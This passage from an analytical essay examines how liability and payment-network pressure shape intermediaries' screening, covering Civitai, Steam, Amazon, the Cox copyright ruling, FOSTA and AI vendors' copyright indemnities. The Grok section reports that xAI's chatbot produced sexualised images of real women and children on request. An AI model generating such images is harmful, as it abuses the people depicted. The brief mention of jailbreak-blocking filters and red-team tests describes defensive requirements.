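In 2025 Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and generate pictures with them, came under similar pressure. The site banned content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped creators from earning money on images of real people and made those images harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the changes to demands from payment processors.

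On 20 May Civitai announced that, despite the concessions, its card processor would stop serving it three days later, and users would then be unable to start memberships or buy "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images. The processor left a day early without warning, according to an update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai promised cryptocurrency and bank payments within a week and said card payments would return in June.

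Civitai then banned all content depicting real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says the earlier changes were an attempt to satisfy a processor that Civitai did not name.

Payment pressure may not have been the only reason for the final ban. Civitai also cited stricter regulation, and on 19 May President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The earlier changes are easier to attribute to the processors, especially since another site gave the same explanation. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also cited the processors when it temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models.

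None of these accounts mentions a high chargeback rate. The processor may have feared a fine under the brand rules, or may just have disliked the business.

### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 Steam, the largest shop for PC games, removed some adult games, and the smaller site itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had been pressing payment companies to act against such shops.

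Mastercard (2025) denied responsibility in August. It said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on gaming sites, and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". But it said it requires merchants to prevent unlawful purchases, including illegal adult content.

Valve, which owns Steam, gave a different account. It said Mastercard had not spoken to it directly, despite Valve's request, but had communicated with processors and their acquiring banks. Valve told the processors that its policy was to sell games that were legal to distribute. The processors rejected this and cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7, on illegal or brand-damaging transactions.

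Both accounts can be true. An acquirer may refuse a game that Mastercard has never looked at because it believes the game could lead to a six-figure fine. If the acquirer earns 50 cents per $100 of sales, a game that sells $10,000 worth a year brings it $50. A one in 2,000 annual chance of a $100,000 fine cancels that income. Refusing the game loses the acquirer so little that it has no reason to find out whether the game is lawful. Bearing losses does lead to more screening here, but much of that screening has little to do with whether anyone has been harmed.

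Neither shop reported how many of the affected games were lawful. If Valve applied its policy correctly, everything it removed was lawful. Itch.io's measure covered every adult game on the site, so it was bound to affect lawful ones. Biometric Update reported that itch.io was looking for processors that would accept material Stripe and PayPal consider objectionable, and was considering stricter age checks.

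The removals also hurt the networks' reputation. Angry players organised a campaign to flood Visa and Mastercard with calls and emails, according to Polygon's *Visa and Mastercard Are Getting Overwhelmed By Gamer Fury Over Censorship*. A payment company worried about its reputation therefore has to guess which side will protest more.

### Grok

A few months later, Grok produced images that were worse than most of what Steam had removed, because they showed real people. People can use Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, through his social network X. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports estimates that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate,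 a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 Grok images, and estimated from this that Grok had made about 23,000 such images in 11 days.

Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reported on 9 January that Grok had limited image generation to paying subscribers. To the extent that the limit worked, anyone who wanted to make an image had to buy a subscription, which tied card payments more closely to the images. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the company said on 14 January it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

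No card network or processor publicly cut off X or xAI, or announced a fine. The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* contrasted this with the industry's long record of aggressive action against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Verge also reported that its reporters could still use a free account to make sexualised images of real people with Grok after the new limits were supposedly in force.

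Card networks could have pressed xAI privately. According to Valve, Mastercard dealt with Steam only through processors and banks, and the public learned of the pressure only because Valve disclosed it. But xAI had many other reasons to act in January, including a worldwide outcry and calls for Apple and Google to remove its apps.

In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued over the images under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) lists only Musk companies as defendants, so these suits don't shift any of the loss to the companies that processed the subscriptions. Musk's AI company says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

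### Why X kept its card payments

Chargebacks explain very little of the difference between these cases, because the buyers mostly got what they wanted, whether a game, Buzz or a subscription to X.

Fines could explain more, because a fixed fine matters less to an acquirer when the site is large. An acquirer that keeps 0.5% of sales earns $5,000 a month from a site with monthly sales of $1 million, so a $100,000 fine would equal 20 months of that income. If the site sells $500 million a month, the acquirer earns back the fine in little more than a day. Large sites lose some of this advantage if the network fines every offending transaction, but an acquirer may doubt that a network would do that to a very large site.

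Steam is a problem for this explanation, since it is a huge merchant and still gave in to the demand. It had to remove only a small part of its catalogue to protect all of its card sales. Civitai could concede less, because adult images were a large part of its appeal, and it was small enough for a processor to do without. X could also have met such a demand fairly easily, by restricting one feature of one product, but nobody is known to have made one, and it is unclear why.

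If reputation alone had driven the payment companies, they would have treated Grok more harshly than Civitai or Steam, because Grok caused a much bigger scandal. But the anger over Grok was aimed mainly at Musk and at regulators, whereas Collective Shout had targeted the payment companies themselves. Those companies must have known about the issue. In August 2025 a coalition of state attorneys general had written to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others about payments for deepfake pornography, threatening legal consequences, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025). The Idaho Attorney General said the coalition had 47 members.

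There are also more innocent explanations. An X subscription covers many things besides Grok's images, while a payment for a Steam game buys only that game. xAI also announced its block within about three weeks, which may have been too soon for a network to finish an investigation.

Bargaining power still seems the most likely explanation, if it includes political power. A payment company that cut off X in January 2026 would have been punishing one of the best-connected businessmen in America, at a time when the federal government was accusing financial companies of dropping customers for political reasons. This is a guess based on three cases, and the contracts that could test it are secret. If it is right, it weakens the idea that bearing losses leads to screening. Acquirers bear the loss from brand-damaging content only when a network decides to fine them, and the network earns fees while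 bearing almost none of the risk.

### Policing lawful customers

Complaints that payment companies punish lawful conduct predate AI images. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about Mastercard's requirements for adult sites. The ACLU (2023) cited surveys in which more than half of sex workers reported a bad experience with a financial institution. In one survey, about one in six had lost or been refused a credit card.

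Under President Trump, the federal government took up a broader version of this complaint, called "debanking". *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry* (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps. An executive order of August 2025 told agencies to ensure that financial institutions judge customers on individual, objective risk. In December, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported that nine large banks had restricted whole lines of lawful business, including adult entertainment, firearms and e-cigarettes. In March 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe.

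In its letter to Visa, the FTC (2026) warned that refusing service over political or religious views might break the law, and told the company not to tolerate such refusals by the banks on its network. That is a kind of gatekeeper liability for too much screening, and it would give a network a reason to restrain over-cautious acquirers. According to Payments Dive, the FTC cited no specific violations by the companies in its letters.

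In April the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, barred themselves from penalising a bank over "reputation risk", meaning harm to its public image that is unrelated to its finances or operations. The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) also bars them from pressing a bank to drop a customer over lawful speech, or solely because the customer's lawful business is politically unpopular. The rule took effect in June, but it places no obligations on banks (FDIC, 2026), so an acquirer can still refuse to handle payments for an adult game because it fears how Mastercard would respond.

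These measures do little for the developers who lost sales on Steam, because the FTC's letter is about politics and religion and the April rule restrains regulators. The measures could still make payment companies more hesitant to drop customers. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to drop an adult business because it suspects trafficking, but worries about being accused of acting on a value judgement.

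The networks respond that they follow the law. Mastercard said so about games. Visa similarly replied that its existing bans on illegal activity were enough when a shareholder proposed that it report on how its systems might help people sell AI-generated abuse images, according to Payment Expert. This position is hard to reconcile with a rule against transactions that merely damage the brand, and the law is often unclear. Payment Expert points out that AI images of children who don't exist fall partly under obscenity laws whose limits are disputed, and that a processor can learn very little from a payment labelled "digital content".

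A coalition of 25 states, territories and New York City urged payment companies to block illegal e-cigarette sales, according to the law firm Steptoe. But the OCC lists e-cigarettes among the lawful businesses that banks had wrongly restricted. An acquirer can satisfy both the coalition and the OCC only by working out which sellers are breaking the law, which costs much more than refusing them all.

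## Liability law for marketplaces, internet providers and websites

Mastercard and Visa put their rules into private contracts, so outsiders rarely learn what an acquirer paid or why it dropped a customer. Court rulings and statutes are public and dated, so it is easier to see what intermediaries did when the law changed. In 2018, Congress exposed websites to more liability for sex trafficking. In 2020 and 2021, California courts ruled that Amazon could be held liable for dangerous goods that other companies sold on its site. In March 2026, the Supreme Court freed internet providers from most liability for their customers' piracy.

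### Was Amazon the seller?

In 2014 a man in Maryland bought a headlamp on Amazon and gave it to friends. Its batteries apparently failed and set fire to their house, causing $313,167 of damage. A company called Dream Light had listed the headlamp and set its price. Amazon stored and packed it, took the payment, and sent Dream Light what was left after fees. The friends' insurer paid for the damage and sued Amazon to recover the money.

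The insurer relied partly on strict liability, which applies to sellers of defective products. In *Erie Insurance Company v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Niemeyer, 2019), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Amazon was not the seller. Under Maryland law a seller is someone who transfers ownership of goods for a price, and Dream Light owned the headlamp until the customer bought it. For this purpose Amazon was in the same position as UPS, which delivered the parcel.

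Judge Motz agreed with the result but was uneasy about it. "Nearly the only thing Amazon did not do was hold title," she wrote, adding that this was "surely no accident". If liability depends on ownership, a company can collect fees without bearing liability by leaving ownership with its suppliers. Motz also noted that Amazon makes it easier for foreign or judgment-proof manufacturers to reach American customers, who may then have nobody to sue.

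In 2016, Angela Bolger paid $12.30 on Amazon for a replacement laptop battery. It exploded a few months later, and she spent two weeks in hospital with burns. The seller, a Hong Kong company trading as "E-Life", ignored her lawsuit, as did another company she sued. Serving papers on a third company, in China, could have taken two to three years.

In *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), the California Court of Appeal held that strict liability applied to Amazon for a battery that a third-party seller sold on its site. The court thought it didn't matter who had owned the battery. It reasoned that making Amazon pay would serve the purposes of strict liability because Amazon might be the only company a victim could reach, could press sellers to make their products safer, and could spread the cost through its fees and contracts. Bolger still had to prove that the battery was defective.

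Amazon's fee on the battery was $4.87, about 40% of the price. If an injury like Bolger's cost $500,000, the fee would cover the expected payout only if fewer than about one battery in 100,000 exploded. Without liability, Amazon earns the fee on every battery sold, no matter how many explode.

Amazon suspended the seller, E-Life, the month after Bolger's purchase because of safety reports about its laptop batteries, and permanently blocked the account three weeks later. But the battery that hurt Bolger was already in her laptop, and Amazon didn't warn her that it might be a fire hazard until after she had been burned and had sued.

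In 2021 another California court, in *Loomis v. Amazon*, extended Amazon's strict liability to a hoverboard that it had never stored or shipped. Judge Wiley made the loss-bearing argument explicitly in a concurring opinion, writing that once Amazon expects to pay for such accidents, it will use its ingenuity to prevent them. Most courts elsewhere had sided with the Fourth Circuit, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Are Online Marketplaces Liable for Product Defects?* (2021). The law firm Buchalter (2026) still described California as leading the expansion of platform liability.

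### What Amazon changed

Amazon was screening sellers well before it lost these cases. It says it blocked more than three billion suspect listings in 2018. By the time of the Bolger ruling, it had also begun requiring new sellers of replacement batteries to provide certification from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product-testing organisation. Amazon's safety team had found a pattern of complaints about certain batteries and sellers. Bolger's lawsuit may have encouraged the change, but no court had yet told Amazon to pay her.

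The clearest change after the rulings concerned money. From September 2021, Amazon extended its refund guarantee to cover injuries and property damage, which it described as going far beyond its legal obligations. Amazon sets out who pays in its policy for sellers:

| Customer's claim | Who pays |
| --- | --- |
| Up to $1,000, seller has proof of insurance | Amazon |
| Up to $1,000, seller fails to provide required proof | Amazon first, then the seller reimburses it |
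| Over $1,000, seller is insured | The seller's insurer |
| Over $1,000, seller is uninsured | The seller |

Amazon may also pay a larger claim that it thinks is valid if the seller or insurer stalls or rejects it. Amazon may then seek reimbursement, but it bears the loss if it can't collect. The guarantee covers medical bills, lost wages and property damage, but not pain and suffering.

Amazon says that claims under $1,000 make up more than 80% of cases, but they probably account for a much smaller share of the money. For example, if 80 claims average $300 and 20 average $20,000, the small claims make up about 6% of the total amount. So Amazon took on many small losses, while its contracts still assigned large ones to sellers and their insurers.

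Amazon sellers who take in $10,000 or more in any month must now carry at least $1 million of liability insurance that also covers Amazon. Before the Bolger ruling, Amazon's contract already required sellers to indemnify it and larger sellers to buy insurance. In 2021 Amazon introduced a network of insurers to make insurance easier to buy.

Insurance can still lead to more screening if insurers do the screening. Amazon may tell them what a seller sells, how much, and what safety complaints and injury claims its products have attracted. The insurers can then charge a dangerous seller more or refuse to cover it, and Amazon can suspend a seller that has no cover. Shavell thought this kind of insurance could preserve an incentive to be careful. Small sellers may escape it, since a seller that takes in $9,000 a month from $12.30 batteries can sell almost 9,000 of them a year without reaching the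 insurance threshold.

Goldman (2021) argued in *California Court Holds Amazon Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items Amazon Didn't Fulfill* that liability could lead marketplaces to cut back their safety work or leave the business, and that Amazon would probably drop some outside sellers and sell the same kinds of goods itself. A large retreat has not happened. By Amazon's own count, independent sellers still made more than 60% of the sales in its store in 2024, roughly the same share as at the time of the Bolger ruling.

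Amazon still acts against some dangerous goods. In July 2026, it and UL won a court order against five e-bike and e-scooter companies they had accused of falsely claiming UL certification, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Amazon and UL win suit over false UL certifications* (2026). Requiring certification does little good if sellers can fake the certificate, but Amazon also had its reputation to protect, and UL its trademark.

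None of this shows that the California rulings made Amazon screen more. A good test would compare dangerous listings that only Californians could buy with listings available only elsewhere, but Amazon runs one national store and changed its policy nationwide. The timing suggests that liability affected who paid for injuries, but any effect on the number of people injured is much harder to detect.

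### Recalls

In July 2024, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission unanimously decided that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 dangerous products that other companies had sold through its warehouses, and was therefore responsible for recalling them. The products included carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work properly, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules.

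Amazon (2025) sued, complaining that the Commission had brought a case against one company instead of writing a general rule. It also noted that the Commission's acting chairman had admitted that the statute was "not perfectly clear" on whether it covered Amazon's warehouse service. On 24 November 2026 a federal court in Maryland ruled for the Commission, which announced the decision the next day. Amazon said it was reviewing its options and had already carried out many of the measures, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

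This ruling doesn't contradict the Fourth Circuit, since a company can be a distributor under the federal safety law without being a seller under Maryland's liability law. It gives Amazon another reason to check what enters its warehouses, because refunding one $12.30 battery costs as much as Amazon earns in fees from selling two and a half. But a recall doesn't compensate people already hurt, and Amazon can avoid the ruling's reasoning for products that sellers ship themselves.

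### What each kind of liability rewards

Strict liability is one of several rules that can make an intermediary pay for harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under a knowledge-based rule, it pays only for harm it knew about and failed to stop.

The invented figures used earlier for Hua and Spier's model show how much the choice matters. The fee there was 20, and blocking half of the harmful customers was best for society. We assume for now that a court can see exactly how much the company audits.

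| Rule | Harmful customers blocked | Company's profit per customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability for the full 1,000 | 60% | 15.27 |
| Strict liability for 800 | 50% | 15.89 |
| Negligence, with a required standard of 50% | 50% | 18.61 |
| Liability only for customers known to be harmful | 0% | 20.00 |

A negligence rule looks very good here. The company does what the court requires, because a company that meets the standard owes nothing for the remaining harm. But the court has to choose the standard. If it mistakenly required the company to block 80%, the company would still comply and make a profit of 16.78, but the auditing would cost slightly more than it was worth to society.

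Courts also can't see audit effort directly. They see policies, staff numbers, training records and logs, so a company facing a negligence suit has a reason to produce whatever will convince a judge. Some of that will prevent harm, but some will only document effort. Strict liability avoids this problem because a check that prevents no harm doesn't reduce the damages the company pays. The court only has to decide whether a defective product or harmful customer caused the loss, not how much screening is enough.

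Negligence law can also penalise a company for inadequate precautions. Steptoe's *Recent Losing Streak for Online Marketplaces Signals Developing Liability Trend* describes a hoverboard case in which a court decided that Amazon was not a seller, but that by emailing customers about safety problems it had taken on a duty to warn them. The email had not mentioned the risk of fire or explosion, or that Amazon had stopped selling hoverboards worldwide. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the company should either send better warnings or send none.

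Under a knowledge-based rule, the company in the table does best by not looking. The rule can still work if other people look and tell the company what they find. Copyright owners can do this because they can search the internet for copies of their songs and films, but a fraud victim usually can't search for the fraudster's account in advance.

### Copyright notices and the Cox ruling

American copyright law has relied on notices from copyright owners since the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which frees them from liability if they meet certain conditions. A site that stores users' files must promptly remove an infringing file when the copyright owner sends a valid notice or the site learns of the infringement another way. An internet provider that only carries data has nothing to remove. Both must have and reasonably enforce a policy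 of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, but neither has to monitor its users.

So the law rewards a host for responding to complaints, but gives it little reason to look for infringement that nobody has complained about. The condition on repeat infringers is more expensive to meet, because an internet provider loses a monthly fee when it closes an account, while a site loses almost nothing by removing a song.

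A court found that Cox, a large internet provider, did not seriously apply its own repeat-infringer policy, so it could not use the safe harbour. In a later case, music companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online to preserve its subscription revenue, even as it cut off customers who didn't pay their bills, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices through a monitoring firm.

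A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or about $6,100 per notice. That is more than ten years of revenue from a household paying $50 a month. A provider that expected even a modest chance of such an award would have had a strong reason to disconnect subscribers.

An appeals court threw out part of the verdict against Cox and ordered a new decision on damages. It rejected vicarious liability, which applies when a company can control the infringement and profits directly from it. Cox's subscribers paid the same flat fee whether they infringed or not, so the court saw no direct profit. The flat fee therefore helped Cox in court, even though it was what gave Cox a reason to keep subscribers who infringed.

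On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the rest. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, but not merely by proving that the provider knew its customers infringed. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says this overturned decades of lower-court rulings that based liability on knowledge.

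In Hua and Spier's terms, the ruling cut an ordinary internet provider's expected payout for an infringing subscriber to almost nothing and left the subscriber's fee unchanged. The provider now has little financial reason to disconnect anyone who pays. It also has less reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions, because the ruling removed most of the liability that the safe harbour protected it from. If losses drive screening, providers should disconnect fewer repeat infringers from 2026 onwards. Disconnection figures would be unusually good evidence, because the ruling changed liability without changing the providers' technology or the number of notices they receive.

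Intermediaries still have some reasons to act. A site that makes money directly from infringing files and can control them may still face vicarious liability, so the safe harbour keeps more of its value for hosts than for internet providers. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wanted to keep other routes to liability open. Many large sites also already have contracts with record labels and studios, who can demand removals as a condition of a licence.

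### Section 230 and FOSTA

For most other harmful content, American law has gone further and removed liability even when the site knows about it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. As Niemeyer explained in the headlamp case, it protects a site from claims over a user's speech but not from claims that the site itself sold a defective product. It also doesn't protect sites from federal criminal charges or copyright claims. Whether it covers what a chatbot writes is disputed.

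Congress passed Section 230 partly because courts had treated online services that moderated posts more harshly than those that didn't. A court had spared CompuServe, an early online service that didn't review what people posted. In 1995 a New York court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Section 230 removed this penalty for moderating and also protected sites that take down objectionable material in good faith. This made screening legally safer, but it also allowed sites not to screen at all.

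Victims of sex trafficking sued Backpage, a classified advertising site that earned most of its money from adult advertisements, and lost because of Section 230. In April 2018 Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also removed Section 230's protection against some civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking.

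Some sites acted before the president had signed FOSTA. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate's vote, saying it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums where sex workers and clients met. Other sites tightened their rules on sexual content. The FBI seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, but it relied on older laws, so Backpage's closure is not evidence of FOSTA's effect.

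When an intermediary earns little from a service, liability can lead it to close the service instead of screening it, as Craigslist did with its personal ads. Checking millions of ads for trafficking would have been expensive, and because the ads were free, the lawful ones brought in no revenue to pay for the checks. Even a very small chance of prosecution made closing the whole section the cheapest choice.

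Researchers have no reliable count of trafficking victims with which to test FOSTA's effect. They can count advertisements, but fewer advertisements on one site may mean that people have moved to another. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that many platforms in this market had moved abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather tips and evidence. The seizure of Backpage, as well as FOSTA, contributed to these changes.

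The effects on sex workers are easier to document. In a survey published in 2020 by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, about 72% of 98 respondents said they faced more economic instability after FOSTA, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group opposed the law and did not survey a random sample, so these percentages may not apply to sex workers overall. Their reports are plausible, though, because sex workers had used the closed sites to find clients without working on the street and to check them before meeting.

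The GAO found that by March 2021 the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new criminal provision, in June 2020, partly because prosecutors were already succeeding with racketeering and money-laundering charges. Nobody had won damages under it. In 2022 a federal appeals court narrowed the civil exception in a case against Reddit, ruling that victims must show that the website's own conduct broke the criminal trafficking law. In practice, they must show that the site knowingly took part in trafficking or knowingly benefited from it, so it is again safer for a site to know less.

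Sites changed a lot in response to FOSTA, though the law had cost almost none of them anything. This fits the idea that potential losses lead companies to restrict customers, but the sites mostly restricted activity that was lawful or at least not trafficking. FOSTA put the largest penalties on sites that intended to help prostitution, but sites with other businesses to protect left most readily.

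### The over-removal problem

FOSTA's critics saw it as an example of a more general problem, that liability makes intermediaries remove lawful material along with the harmful. Suppose a post earns a website one cent, is worth 50 cents to the people who write and read it, and has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is ten cents, so society is better off with the post. But a site liable for the full harm would expect to lose nine cents by keeping the post, so it would take it down.

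Hua and Spier's result that wrongful blocking makes platforms audit less doesn't resolve this. In their model, the platform's fee takes everything a safe customer gains, so the platform bears the full loss when it blocks one by mistake. A free website collects only a small part of what its users gain, so it loses very little by blocking them.

One remedy is to let people challenge removals. Under the copyright safe harbour, a user can send a counter-notice, and the site must restore the material after about two weeks unless the copyright owner sues. Someone who knowingly sends a false notice can owe damages. This helps users who know the law and are willing to argue, but many people accept the removal. It also doesn't help users when a site closes an entire section.

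Another solution is to set liability below the full harm. If the website owed only $90 for each $1,000 of harm, its expected payout on the ordinary post would fall to 0.9 cents, and it would keep the post. It would still remove a post with a 5% chance of causing the same harm, because the expected payout would be $4.50. The site gains so little from any single post that liability for even a small fraction of the harm is enough to make it remove the very dangerous ones.

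Partial liability leaves victims with less compensation unless somebody else makes up the difference. It can also be too low to make companies screen if they earn more from each customer. In the earlier example with a fee of 20, any liability below 400 led to no screening. A reduction in liability that would protect lawful posts on a free website could therefore leave a marketplace that keeps 40% of the price with no reason to check its sellers.

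## AI companies that promise to cover customers' copyright claims

Courts and lawmakers decided what Amazon, Cox and Craigslist might have to pay, but AI companies have taken on one kind of loss voluntarily. If a copyright owner sues a business customer for publishing something a model generated, the AI company will often defend the customer and pay the damages or settlement.

In September 2023, Microsoft promised to cover copyright claims against customers over the output of Copilot, its AI assistant. Lucariello (2023), in *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment*, described the promise as a response to customers' worries and said it applied only if they used the product's built-in guardrails. Microsoft already defended customers against claims that its products infringed someone's rights, and the promise extended that protection to output. An analyst quoted by Directions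 on Microsoft (2023), an advisory firm, asked whether the promise was enforceable while it was in a blog post but not yet in the contracts. It has since been added to them. Google and OpenAI announced similar promises that autumn, and Anthropic's took effect on 1 January 2024, according to the announcement quoted by Durner in *Anthropic Indemnification*.

### How the promise works

A language model sometimes reproduces a passage from its training data almost word for word. A customer who publishes that passage can infringe copyright without knowing that anyone owns the text, because American law doesn't require intent.

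A customer who faces a lawsuit notifies the AI company, which takes over the defence and pays the bill. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let it choose the lawyers and the strategy, but the customer can reasonably reject a settlement that requires the customer to admit wrongdoing. Anthropic and Amazon exempt these payments from the liability caps in their contracts.

The promise to cover customers' copyright claims may make AI companies bear losses that the law would otherwise have left with those customers. However, it is unclear how far the Cox ruling protects an AI company, since the company's own model produces the copy.

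### What five suppliers cover

The table compares the current terms of Microsoft, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Google Cloud, Anthropic and AWS, which is Amazon's cloud business.

| Supplier | What it covers | If the customer turns the filters off | Notable gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Output of paid business products | No cover | Free and consumer products |
| OpenAI | Output of its API and business versions of ChatGPT | No cover | Output that the customer modified; test versions |
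| Google | Unmodified output; training data | No cover for output | Actions taken by AI agents |
| Anthropic | Output; training data | No filter condition | Claims caused by the customer's changes; patents |
| Amazon | Output of its own models and listed services | No cover | Other companies' models |

All five refuse to pay if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. They also exclude trademark claims over output used in trade. Free users are generally not covered (JD Supra, *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*).

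For customers who edit the model's output, coverage depends heavily on the promise's wording. OpenAI's promise doesn't apply to output that was "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" other companies' products. Read literally, this would exclude a magazine that tidied up an AI draft before printing it. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes, so a customer who corrected a comma in a copied paragraph shouldn't lose coverage.

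Promises to cover training data claims apply to a different kind of lawsuit, in which a copyright owner argues that the model is unlawful because of the data used to train it. Customers have no control over that data, and Google's clause on training data doesn't require them to use filters.

Amazon also sells access to other companies' models, but it promises to cover copyright claims only for its own. It knows what it trained its own models on and can't easily check the rest. So Amazon bears losses on some of the models it sells and comes closer to just collecting fees on others. Comparing how hard it works to prevent copying in each group would be a good test of whether bearing losses matters, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

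Some suppliers make no promise at all. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, excludes claims that output infringes somebody's rights.

### Microsoft's conditions

To be covered, a business that uses Microsoft's Copilot as sold mainly has to avoid tampering with Copilot's safety systems. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI Service. A business that builds its own product on that service controls many of the settings, so it must meet more conditions. These are listed in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, and most took effect on 1 December 2023.

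The customer must give the model a standing instruction to avoid infringing copyright. It must also test whether its product reproduces other people's material, for example by having testers try to make it do so, and address any significant, continuing reproduction it finds. It must keep a report of the test results and give it to Microsoft if there is a claim.

The required filters depend on the product. A writing assistant must block both "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, and text that matches protected material. A coding assistant must also block jailbreaks, but it can either block matching code or show it with a citation to its licence, which the customer must then comply with. Showing the code is a sensible option because programmers publish a lot of code that anyone may reuse if they follow certain rules, such as crediting the author.

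Some customers want users to see text immediately, while the filter is still checking it. Since May 2024, Microsoft has not covered text that the filter flags afterwards.

Microsoft requires no filter for image generators beyond the general instruction and testing, so it accepts the risk of copied images without making customers screen for them in the same way. This may be because judging whether a picture is too close to a protected cartoon character is much harder than finding a copied paragraph.

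When customers ask Microsoft to defend them, they must prove that they met the conditions. A customer that turns off the text filter can still use the model, but Microsoft won't cover claims over text produced that way. The customer may also have to defend Microsoft against such a claim, because Microsoft's terms waive that duty only for customers who meet the conditions.

### A customer that gets sued

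Suppose a travel company uses Azure to build a tool that writes city guides. One guide contains 400 words from a published guidebook, and the publisher sues. The case costs $200,000 in legal fees and settles for $50,000.

If the filters were on but missed the passage, the company shows Microsoft its settings, its instruction to the model and its test report, and Microsoft pays the $250,000. The company pays it instead if it had turned off the text filter, or if the filters were on but an editor recognised the passage and published it anyway.

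To see how this affects the company's choices, suppose the filter reduces the chance of such a lawsuit from 0.5% to 0.1% a year. These figures are invented, and the table shows the company's expected yearly cost:

| Supplier's promise | Filter on | Filter off | What the company saves by filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $250 | $1,250 | $1,000 |
| Pays whatever the customer does | $0 | $0 | $0 |
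| Pays only if the filter is on | $0 | $1,250 | $1,250 |

An unconditional promise would remove the customer's reason to filter, a problem Shavell described with insurance. Microsoft solves this by making its promise conditional on filtering, which gives the customer more reason to filter than having no cover would. If filtering cost the customer $1,100 a year in delays and wrongly blocked text, it would filter only under the conditional promise.

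Microsoft bears the expected $250 cost of passages the filter misses, which gives it a reason to improve the filter, but the contracts don't show how often or how much Microsoft pays.

Requiring customers to keep the filter on only influences those who worry about being sued. Someone selling copied novels through a company with no assets loses nothing by turning it off, and Microsoft's promise wouldn't cover deliberate copying anyway. Copyright cover therefore fits Tsoy's model of established firms, but it is much weaker evidence about customers who intend to do harm.

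### Did the promise produce the filters?

AI companies also had their own lawsuits to worry about, so they might have built the filters anyway. The order of events helps:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, already has a filter for suggestions that match public code |
| November 2022 | Programmers sue GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot |
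| September 2023 | Microsoft promises to cover business users of its Copilots |
| October 2023 | Music publishers sue Anthropic, partly over song lyrics in its model's output |
| November 2023 | Microsoft requires GitHub customers who want cover to block matching code or follow its licence; it also previews filters for copied material on Azure |
| December 2023 | Azure customers need the filters for cover; *The New York Times* sues Microsoft and OpenAI |
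| August 2025 | Anthropic agrees to settle a lawsuit over pirated books |

The promise can't have caused GitHub to build its filter, because the filter existed almost a year earlier. GitHub also had the filter before the programmers sued, though not before the complaints that led to the lawsuit. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist, said publicly that Copilot had reproduced large chunks of his code even with the filter on. Starting in November 2023, customers had to use the filter, or comply with the licences it found, to be covered.

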